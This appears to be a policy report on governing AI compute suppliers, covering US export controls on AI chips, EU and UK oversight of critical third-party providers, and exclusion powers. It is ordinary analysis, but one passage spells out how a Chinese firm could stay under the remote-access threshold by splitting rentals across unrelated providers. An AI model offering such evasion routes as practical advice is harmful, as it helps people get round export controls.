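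If the sale needs a licence, BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and applies a published review standard. The standard can be a presumption of approval, where officials need a reason to refuse; a presumption of denial, which the applicant has to overcome; or case-by-case review. Most advanced chips for China face a presumption of denial, but in January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. For these chips, the applicant must show that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

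Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, paid BIS a $252 million penalty in February 2026. It had used its Korean subsidiary to send machines worth $126 million to a Chinese company on the Entity List without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allowed. Bosch reported its own illegal sales of about $72 million to Huawei and settled for half their value. At the maximum rate, a chip maker that illegally sold $1 billion of goods would owe $2 billion, about what Nvidia takes in every day and a half. Wilful violators can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

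The settlement with Applied Materials comes close to a judgement on the firm itself. The company agreed to several audits and to annual certifications, and the compliance staff and senior trade executives responsible no longer work there. BIS can also impose a harsher sanction, the denial order, which bars a company from American exports altogether. It imposed one on the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE in April 2018, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. BIS lifted the order that July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. Withdrawing an entity licence would have had much the same effect, but ZTE had not needed approval to enter the market, and BIS acted only after repeated violations.

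### From the Diffusion Rule to the remote-access rule

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied mainly to China. BIS extended them to more countries a year later. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required exporters to have a licence, or an exception from one, to send advanced chips anywhere in the world.

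The AI Diffusion Rule would have left eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, almost unrestricted. Most other countries would have had national caps. A small buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

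Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Officials drafted a new worldwide licensing system in March 2026, but BIS had issued no replacement by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren complained about the delay. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally abolished the Diffusion Rule and replaced its worldwide licence with narrower controls aimed mostly at China.

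The new rule closes a gap in the headquarters test, which barred a Chinese company from buying H100s in Malaysia but did not clearly bar it from renting them there. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

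### What the remote-access rule requires

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, firms from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP of computing power, which is about 300 Blackwell chips. The threshold is based on how much capacity the customer can use, regardless of how long it rents the chips.

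An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing capacity between buildings, because BIS adds up "linked data centres", separate sites that share resources or workloads as a single pool, even if only software connects them. It is less clear whether to add up the capacity rented by unrelated Chinese tenants. WilmerHale counts the access of all companies within the rule's scope, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the threshold. Two unrelated Chinese firms renting 200 Blackwell chips each would exceed 12 million TPP on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's.

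**Customer checks.** The exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether people or firms from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is the most important change for chip sellers, because under the ordinary test BIS has to show what a seller knew, which is hard to do when the seller asked few questions.

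The control still applies after chips are delivered abroad. If a data centre later starts supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold, its operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Sellers must warn buyers of this. Katten advises operators to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their customer contracts. These are largely the gatekeeping duties that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers, but they concern the customer's nationality rather than what it does with its models.

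A data centre that already supplied restricted-country firms on a large scale has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but gets no response. It also describes the threshold for this duty only as "significant" computing power. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) expects BIS to mean 12 million TPP there too.

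An exception covers computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as shopping sites and social networks do, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. The exception may suit Chinese e-commerce firms, but Katten found a passage in BIS's introduction to the rule that seems to require a licence for these customers after 90 days.

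BIS also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there were more likely to divert chips. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the total processing performance (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

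In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into a group of favoured countries, citing its military partnership with the United States and its promise to invest as much in American infrastructure as it spends on AI infrastructure at home. The UAE government and certain companies can now receive advanced chips there without a licence. Other recipients in the UAE still need one, but BIS presumes approval.

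The table combines A&O Shearman's and Katten's accounts of how BIS treats shipments of advanced AI chips.

| Shipment | Licence needed? | Review standard |
|---|---|---|
| To China, or to a Chinese-headquartered firm anywhere | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for H200-class chips |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American-owned | Case by case |
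| To the UAE | Yes, unless the recipient and every user are preapproved | Presumption of approval |
| To any foreign data centre renting more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country firms | Yes | Case by case |
| To an ordinary customer in Germany or Japan | No | None |
| From one American company to another, inside the United States | No | None |

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

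A hypothetical Malaysian-owned company wants to buy 864 Blackwell chips, in 12 racks, for a new data centre. Each chip has a TPP of about 40,000. The company plans to rent five of the racks to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet firm.

The seller needs a licence simply because the chips are going to Malaysia and the buyer is not American. BIS will consider how well Malaysia controls exports and how much it cooperates with American enforcement.

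The tenant is a separate reason for requiring a licence. BIS disregards the subsidiary's Singapore address because its parent is headquartered in China. Five racks hold 360 chips with a combined TPP of 14.4 million, which is over the threshold. Four racks, at 11.5 million TPP, would be just under it.

An older control may apply to the smaller amount. BIS said in November that exporters have always needed a licence if a Chinese firm buys the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Four racks are a third of this data centre but could be more than half of a smaller one. The table shows four versions of the deal.

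| Chinese tenant rents | Combined TPP | Share of the data centre | Remote-access rule applies? | Older control applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 racks of 12 | 11.5 million | 33% | No | No |
| 4 racks of 7 | 11.5 million | 57% | No | Yes |
| 5 racks of 12 | 14.4 million | 42% | Yes | No |
| 3 racks of 8 at each of two linked sites | 17.3 million | 38% | Yes | No |

If the Malaysian company won't name its tenants, the seller has to assume the worst about them when it applies for a licence, or drop the sale. If the company names them and the Chinese firm takes only four racks, the sale needs only the Malaysian licence. If the Chinese firm asks for a fifth rack a year later, the Malaysian company itself has to apply to BIS. It doesn't have to apply to its own government. However, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade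 minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

If Amazon owned the data centre, its supplier could ship the racks to Malaysia without a licence by filing monthly reports. The five-rack tenancy would still require a licence, because the remote-access control has no exemption for American operators. The control would also apply if the tenant were an Indonesian start-up that used the racks to train a model for a Chinese company.

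The Chinese firm's simplest way round the rule is to rent four racks from each of several unrelated providers. Four racks running at full speed could perform 10^25 operations, ControlAI's proposed threshold for a training licence, in a little over five months. Four such contracts would give the firm nearly 1,200 chips. BIS might argue that the firm had linked the sites by running one workload across them, but the rule creates no office to receive every provider's records, so officials might never notice.

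### Approved designers and preapproved customers

Of BIS's rules, those for chip designers come closest to licensing suppliers themselves. BIS wrote them after Huawei, which was on the Entity List, used a front company called Sophgo to order AI chip components from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. TSMC relied on its customer's account of what the chips were for, and Huawei obtained millions of them, according to a letter from Representative John Moolenaar quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

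In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip they make with advanced technology is a controlled data-centre chip, whatever the customer claims. A foundry can overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside the restricted countries, and attesting that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. One of 24 approved packaging companies can give the same assurance. Otherwise, the foundry can overcome the presumption only if the chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".

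An approved designer is one that the government has vetted. The original list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI, which is developing a chip with Broadcom, was not on it. Later applicants have to describe their ownership and record-keeping, and officials can visit them before deciding. The committee that decides is the one that decides who goes on the Entity List. It considers:

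- whether the company has obeyed export controls and uses chips for legitimate purposes
- whether it can prevent others from misusing or diverting computing power
- its relationships with American and foreign companies
- the export controls of the country where it has its headquarters

A company from a restricted country cannot apply. An approved designer must report any material change promptly, and BIS can suspend or revoke its status.

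This looks much like an entity licence, but the inquiry is much narrower than a casino regulator's. The committee mainly wants to know whether a designer will tell foundries the truth about its chips, and does not investigate directors' private finances or the company's debts. Officials chose the companies on the original list without applications, using information the government already had. A refused applicant faces no new restriction, and its foundry can still seek a licence for particular orders. I see nothing in the published criteria that would have required Nvidia to report its chief executive's relationship with Alice Huang, though a strict official might call it a material change.

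A chip designer can have provisional authorized status without being vetted. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in an allied country on either of two BIS lists, have no parent in a restricted country, and agree to give information to its foundry. The foundry reports to BIS each quarter on what it made for the designer and includes a know-your-customer (KYC) questionnaire, in which any unexplained "yes" is a red flag. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers in Israel, which is on neither list, cannot use this route and need full approval.

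After 31 December 2026, a designer will qualify for the provisional status only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the deadline from April, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected about 20 more companies to win approval.

The whole scheme may have had no force for about 18 months. It told foundries when to presume that a chip was controlled, but the Diffusion Rule required them to get a licence to send such a chip to most countries. That requirement may have disappeared when the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, as Warren argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Moolenaar, a Republican, made a similar complaint in August, but he thought many companies had kept following the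 stricter reading, so the practical damage is uncertain. He proposed a separate worldwide licence rule for foundries, and BIS adopted one in November.

The new version gives BIS power over chip designers, because a foundry needs a licence to export a controlled data-centre chip to any country if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so if BIS removed Nvidia from the approved list, TSMC would apparently need permission to ship those chips even to the United States. BIS could thus restrain Nvidia's domestic business without any law that licenses Nvidia. Doing so would also cut off the chip supply of most of the American AI industry, so the threat is hard to believe against Nvidia, but it is credible against a small designer with a doubtful owner.

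BIS had a comparable scheme for cloud providers and has just abolished it. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let a foreign data centre apply for a single approval, after which exporters could send it advanced chips without separate licences. Under this scheme, officials did look at the supplier's own security. According to Capacity, an applicant had to submit a detailed cybersecurity plan, and an approved operator had to file regular reports, strictly control who entered and accept inspections.

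The Diffusion Rule split the scheme into two statuses. Companies from the United States and close allies could get a single approval covering data centres almost anywhere, while others could get approval country by country. An American company with the broader status had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. BIS's published conditions also included 60 days' notice before a company moved chips between countries.

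These conditions ended with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The nearest surviving equivalent is the list of preapproved entities in the UAE, but the companies on it qualified through a diplomatic agreement that included promises of investment. The exemption applies only if the recipient and all end users are on the list, so a preapproved Emirati data centre with an unlisted tenant would still need a licence. The remote-access control also applies in full.

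An approval of this kind offers limited security. In August 2025 BIS cancelled a similar status that had let foreign chip makers, including Samsung and SK hynix, equip their factories in China without individual licences. It gave them 120 days to apply for licences and did not accuse any of them of wrongdoing. Its stated reason was that American factories had no such privilege. A company that built a data centre relying on such an approval would want firmer protection, such as a rule that officials could revoke it only for a breach.

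### Can BIS regulate computing as a service?

For years BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). The customer sends in data and receives results, and the chip stays where it is. Cloud companies built their compliance programmes on this advice.

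BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it control access to chips through the cloud. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate did not, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency thought it needed a new law. That support would count against BIS in court, but it is hardly decisive, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

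The argument for BIS begins with its power over hardware. The Export Control Reform Act lets it control "in-country transfers", which the Act defines to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. If a Malaysian operator switches from serving local banks to serving a Chinese AI developer, BIS can argue that the chips have a new end use. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls.

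The argument against is that the operator uses the chips the same way in both cases, by selling computing time. A new customer changes who receives the service, but Congress gave BIS power over items. On this view, the failed bill would have given BIS the missing power.

BIS's case is probably strongest for new sales. It can require a licence for a shipment because of what the buyer intends to do, as it has always done for weapons, and the chips are undoubtedly exports. Its case is weaker for operators whose chips arrived lawfully before November and who already had tenants. WilmerHale notes that BIS tells these operators to get a licence within 90 days without identifying the prohibition the licence would lift.

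A court may never decide the question. The Act exempts BIS from the general law on challenging agency rules, so a company would have to argue that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether, or break the rule and defend itself. A 2024 Supreme Court decision would help the company, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. But a data-centre operator that sued would still depend on BIS to license its next generation of chips. The customer-identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 is based on emergency-powers law, which might give the government a stronger legal basis because it covers foreigners' transactions more broadly.

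### A sale in Texas

Nvidia needs no export licence to supply racks for a data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides computing power to OpenAI, because the racks stay in the country. No export rule obliges Nvidia to ask about the customer's owners, the security of the building or the model that OpenAI will train. The same is true when Google installs its own TPUs in Iowa. Most of the computing power behind the leading American models is therefore outside the export control system, except for the foundry's duties when the chips are made.

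The remote-access rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Virginia. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have required the cloud provider to verify the company's identity.

Some controls apply inside the United States. According to SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, BIS treats disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in a meeting or on a factory tour. Permanent residents are exempt. A chip designer may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer in California can read certain design files. The requirement depends on the employee's nationality and the documents involved, so an executive who is an American citizen would not be reviewed.

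BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges. Officials were worried about what Chinese buyers would do with the chip, and did not suggest that Nvidia was unfit to sell it elsewhere. The remote-access rule lets BIS send similar notices about data centres.

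Export controls can also apply to what a developer makes, and in June 2026 the US government used them on Anthropic's models. BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, a year earlier, and it deleted that control in November. Any future restriction on a particular model would therefore probably need an order directed at the company or a new entry on the control list.

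Such a restriction could affect suppliers as much as the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Claude, would have to know which foreign customers they could still serve. If BIS treated a model's weights as controlled technology, the developer might also need licences to let foreign engineers in San Francisco work with the weights.

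## How regulators oversee critical suppliers to banks and essential services

Export controls hardly affect sales within a country, but banking law can cover domestic suppliers. Banks need a licence, while the firms that sell them software and cloud computing do not. When many banks depend on the same supplier, some governments now designate it as a critical third party and supervise it directly. The supplier still needs no licence and regulators do not vet its directors, but it must let inspectors in and answer their questions.

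The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, has monitored banks' reliance on cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury (2024). In 2021 the committee concluded that this reliance could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw the providers directly. A bank can check its own supplier, but it can't easily find out how many of its competitors would also be disrupted if that supplier failed.

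### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Under *Chapter V* of the Act, each firm keeps a register of all its contracts for IT services and marks those that support "critical or important functions", roughly the activities whose loss would cause serious damage. It reports new contracts to its regulator at least once a year and provides the full register on request.

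The standard form covers the supplier's ultimate parent, the country where it stores data, how hard it would be to replace, and the subcontractors behind the most important services. A bank that uses accounting software running on Amazon's servers may therefore have to list Amazon as well as the software company.

The Act also sets some terms of the contract between a bank and its supplier. A supplier of critical services must give the bank and its regulators unrestricted rights to inspect and audit it, and must keep providing those services for a transition period if the bank leaves. The bank must consider before signing whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and it must have a tested plan for leaving.

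Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, then pool the registers and look for suppliers that matter to the whole system. Article 31 gives them four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of firms that use it and the size of their assets
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it
- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions
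- how hard it would be for them to switch

A later regulation sets numerical thresholds for these criteria. Broadly, a supplier passes the first stage if firms holding at least 10% of the assets in some part of the industry use it for critical functions. The authorities then assess the rest of the evidence. The supplier has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* The first round ran from April to November 2025.

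The European Securities and Markets Authority's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 critical third-party providers. They include the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. The list also includes Equinix and InterXion, which lease out data-centre space, so it covers the kind of landlord that refused to register in Nevada. Of the five largest owners of AI compute, only Meta is missing. Nvidia, CoreWeave and all independent AI developers are also absent.

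Each designated supplier has a lead overseer. The European Banking Authority fills this role for all 19, according to PwC Legal's *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The lead overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or the use of subcontractors. The suppliers pay for this through annual fees, which began in 2026 and rise with turnover from a minimum of €50,000.

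The overseer can fine a supplier for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on what it has done about a recommendation, but not for rejecting the recommendation itself. The fine can be up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over the full period. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publicise a refusal that it finds unconvincing.

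Beyond that, regulators have to act through the banks. Article 42 lets national regulators, as a last resort, order banks to suspend some or all use of a supplier's service, or to end the contract. Regulators must first warn the banks and consider whether a suspension would disrupt business, which it almost certainly would with Amazon or Microsoft. No regulator appears to have used the power.

The EU's reach into American companies is also uncertain. Banks may keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within a year. The overseer can inspect a site abroad only if the supplier consents and the foreign government does not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts that the EU will have much control over American cloud groups, even with their subsidiaries on the list of designated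 suppliers. The doubts are reasonable, since a subsidiary in Dublin may depend on engineers in Seattle to change the software.

### Britain's version

In Britain the Treasury designates suppliers as critical third parties, usually after a financial regulator recommends it. The test is whether their failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

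The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Members of Parliament had also asked for AI providers to be designated (Linklaters, 2026, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*), but the Treasury has not designated any developer.

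Designated firms must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends, so Amazon's sales of computing power to Anthropic are outside their remit. Designation is not the same as authorisation, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The rules also forbid suppliers to advertise their designation as official approval. Because a licence is official approval, a licensing scheme for AI suppliers could not copy this sensible precaution.

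British regulators apparently cannot fine a critical third party, but they can censure it publicly and prohibit or restrict its services to financial firms. An order prohibiting or restricting services binds the supplier itself, whereas the EU has to give its order to thousands of banks. Britain therefore has the stronger final sanction, but almost no penalties between that and public censure.

The two regimes cooperate under a January 2026 agreement. EU inspectors may visit British premises, normally after three to six weeks' notice, if the supplier consents and British regulators do not object. British inspectors can make similar visits in the EU. Mondaq's *ESAs And UK Regulators Sign Memorandum Of Understanding On Cross Border Oversight* notes that the agreement is not binding and that either side can end it on 30 days' notice.

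### American bank examiners

The United States has had a simpler rule since the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. If a bank hires another company to do certain work, federal bank regulators can examine that work as though the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the contract within 30 days. Regulators choose which suppliers to examine, without needing a minister to designate them, and concentrate on those with many bank customers. They share their reports with the banks that use the supplier but do not publish them.

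Regulators' power to examine banks' suppliers can be hard to use in practice. In April 2019 Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon let them read some documents on its own laptops but would not let them take any away. A few months later Capital One disclosed that a hacker had taken the data of about 100 million Americans from its systems on Amazon's cloud. The bank's regulator fined Capital One $80 million for managing its move to the cloud badly, but did not fine Amazon.

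### Cybersecurity law for essential services

Outside banking, the EU's NIS2 directive, adopted on the same day as DORA, covers energy, transport, health, water and other sectors. Each covered organisation must manage the security of its direct suppliers. EU governments can also jointly assess the risks in a whole supply chain, which can lead to restrictions on high-risk suppliers.

NIS2 also covers cloud and data-centre companies directly, whoever their customers are, and requires them to register. For the largest, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A persistent offender's chief executive can be temporarily banned from managing the company. This is the closest these laws come to casino regulators' power over key persons, although it applies only after a breach. Makers of electronics and machinery fall under a lighter tier, which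 probably includes ASML. In May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 member states that they had not fully written the directive into national law.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would come closer to the banking model. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* describes how it would extend existing cybersecurity law to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "designated critical suppliers". A regulator could designate a firm that directly supplies an essential service if a cyber incident at the firm could interrupt that service and seriously affect the economy or daily life. The government's usual example is Synnovis, which analyses blood tests for London hospitals. A cyberattack on Synnovis in June 2024 forced the hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the law at the time did not cover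 the company.

The Bill would cover data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 125 kilowatts, so a cloud provider would reach its threshold with fewer than 600 chips, while a developer that built its own data centre could run over 5,000 before the law applied. The higher threshold for private sites makes sense if the danger is that many customers lose service at once, but less sense if the danger is theft of a model, because a model is worth stealing from either kind of site.

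The Bill passed the House of Commons and reached the House of Lords on 25 June 2026. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expected the Lords to begin detailed scrutiny on 1 September and the Bill to become law late in the year, but most duties would not apply until about 2028.

### What the oversight has produced so far

The best published evidence comes from the incidents that financial firms report. EU firms reported 3,383 major IT incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them, nearly 1,000, began with a supplier, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. About half of all the incidents were system failures, and only a tenth were cyberattacks. Two-thirds caused little or no disruption. This supports the view that ordinary breakdowns at suppliers are worth a regulator's time, but one year of figures cannot show whether oversight reduces them.

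Large outages have continued. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* mentions a Google Cloud failure that affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and a 24-hour failure at Microsoft in November. Both companies were under European and British oversight by then, though regulators probably spend most of the first year reading documents. Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have published findings about any individual supplier, so outsiders cannot tell whether inspectors had noticed the weaknesses beforehand.

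More suppliers are likely to join the lists. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight, said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. DORA lets a company apply to be designated, which may appeal to a developer that must answer the same questions from hundreds of banks. For now, the EU authorities are asking banks to manage the risks of frontier AI models. Their July 2026 statement on the subject created no new duties for developers, as Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains.

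### What is missing when the customer is an AI developer

All these regimes depend on the power regulators already had over the suppliers' customers. A bank keeps its register because its supervisor can punish it for failing to. The supplier accepts inspections because the bank cannot lawfully sign a contract without them, and the bank obeys an order to stop using the supplier because it needs its licence.

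A frontier AI developer in the United States has no such supervisor. Nobody is responsible for collecting its supplier contracts, and no official could order it to move its models out of a badly secured data centre. A legislature could designate Amazon as critical to AI now, but the regulator would have to guess which developers relied on Amazon and for what, apart from what Anthropic's prospectus disclosed.

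The EU is closer. Its AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, so officials there already know who the customers are. They would still need a register of suppliers. With perhaps a dozen developers to cover, against nearly 19,000 financial firms under DORA, it could be short and detailed. For each supplier, a developer might record:

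- the legal name and ultimate parent
- the chips supplied, their total processing performance and the address of each site
- the share of the developer's total compute
- whether the supplier stores model weights in a form that its staff could copy
- the notice either side must give, and the developer's estimate of how long a replacement would take
- the firms behind the supplier, including the landlord, chip designer, foundry and memory maker

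The last item would be the most revealing, because it would show that every company selling compute to Anthropic depends on TSMC. The notice periods would also matter, since either side can end the SpaceXAI deal with 90 days' notice.

The regulator would then have to decide what to protect. Bank regulators want services to continue because people need to be paid and to buy food. The case for continuity is less clear for AI, since some people who worry about frontier models would welcome an interruption in training. But hospitals, banks and government departments use finished models every day, and developers need compute to monitor those models for misuse. Continuity rules could cover the use and monitoring of finished models but not training.

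### Draft criteria for a critical AI supplier

Two tests would fit the dangers better than a single score. A supplier would be critical for *security* if its staff could copy the weights of a frontier model. It would be critical for *continuity* if it supplied, directly or through other firms, at least a quarter of the compute of two or more frontier developers, and those developers could not replace it within six months.

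The security test has no minimum size because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. It would also give providers a reason to use encryption, since a provider that could prove its staff were unable to read the weights would fall outside the test.

The 25% threshold is harder to justify. DORA's 10% threshold works for thousands of firms, but among ten developers, one developer is already 10% of the total. Broadcom has about 18% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion of spending commitments, SpaceXAI up to 13%, Google 13% and Amazon 12%, so a 10% threshold would catch all four and a 25% threshold would catch none. But spending is a poor measure of dependence because the contracts run for different periods. The regulator should use the capacity recorded in the register instead.

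The table applies the two tests to some of the main suppliers. The answers are estimates, since no register exists to check them against.

| Supplier | Could its staff copy frontier weights? | Behind a quarter of two developers' compute? | Replaceable in six months? | Critical for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Probably | Uncertain | Only partly | Security, perhaps continuity |
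| CoreWeave | Depends on encryption | Unlikely | Mostly | Security, unless weights are encrypted |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Continuity |
| TSMC | No | Yes | No | Continuity |
| SK hynix | No | Probably | No | Continuity |
| ASML | No | Yes | Borderline | Perhaps continuity |
| Foxconn | No | Perhaps | Yes | Neither |

ASML is a borderline case. If it stopped shipping machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they have, but only while they had spare parts and engineers to maintain them.

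A licensing regime for AI suppliers modelled on DORA would have to drop its exemption for companies that supply only their own corporate group. DORA exempts these companies from designation on the assumption that the group's supervisor already oversees them. In AI, no supervisor oversees the data centres that serve only their owner's models, and the exemption would leave them out.

The duties would differ too. A cloud provider that was critical for security would accept inspections of its data centres and report break-ins, and the regulator could order developers to remove their model weights from a site that failed inspection. The order would be disruptive, but a developer with several providers could comply. TSMC's customers have no alternative supplier, so a regulator could usefully ask TSMC only for a tested recovery plan, early warning of shortages and an agreed order of priority for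 its remaining output, and even that would need Taiwan's cooperation.

Europe may get partial oversight of AI developers' suppliers sooner, through its rules on banks' technology suppliers. If the EU designated Anthropic under DORA, the lead overseer could ask for its cloud contracts and make recommendations about its subcontractors. The overseer could use these powers only to protect the banks that use Claude, so it would have much more reason to ask what happens if Amazon's servers fail than to ask about a cluster that Anthropic uses only for training.

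## Excluding a supplier: the powers and the safeguards

An exclusion order bars firms from buying from a named supplier, or from using what it has already sold them. A government can issue one without a licensing scheme. A regulator that did license AI suppliers would need a similar power, because refusing a licence achieves nothing if developers can keep dealing with the firm.

### What an order has to settle

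Exclusion laws set a condition for their use, usually a finding that the supplier endangers national security. The exact wording matters. Some laws require a risk that an enemy will sabotage a product, while others require only a risk that someone will interfere with it. In 2026 Anthropic won a case under a law of the first kind and lost one under a law of the second.

The evidence often includes intelligence that the government will not show to the supplier. British courts can hear it in closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer argues the supplier's case but cannot discuss the secret material with the supplier. American judges can read classified files that the supplier's lawyers never see. In both countries, the supplier may have to respond to a summary of the secret evidence.

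Notice, a chance to reply and written reasons let the supplier correct mistakes before they do damage. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the D.C. Circuit requires the government to disclose its unclassified evidence first and let the company rebut it, unless the government can show a particular need for speed.

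An order must also specify which products and customers it covers, how long those customers have to comply and whether anyone receives compensation. Customers have a stronger claim to compensation than the supplier, since they bought the equipment lawfully and must now replace it.

The table compares five powers. The time limits come from each power's best-known case, or from the text of the law where there is no case.

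| Power | Trigger | Who must obey | Supplier's chance to answer | Time to comply | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK telecoms directions | National security, if the order is proportionate | Network operators | Consultation, unless secrecy prevents it | Huawei in 5G: over five years | None |
| US Commerce rules on foreign technology | Undue risk from a firm tied to a foreign adversary | Anyone subject to US law | 30 days to answer a first finding | Kaspersky: 30 days for new sales, about 100 for updates | None |
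| US federal procurement exclusion | Supply-chain risk to government systems | Agencies, and contractors on federal work | 30 days, but an agency can postpone this if the matter is urgent | Anthropic: 180 days | None |
| US "rip and replace" | A finding by Congress or a security agency | Carriers that take federal subsidies | Depends on who made the finding | One year from first payment, with extensions | Up to $4.98 billion for smaller carriers |
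| EU proposal of January 2026 | Supplier controlled from a country the EU has designated | Firms in 18 critical sectors | Can apply for an exemption | 36 months in mobile networks | None |

### Huawei, Kaspersky and the European proposal

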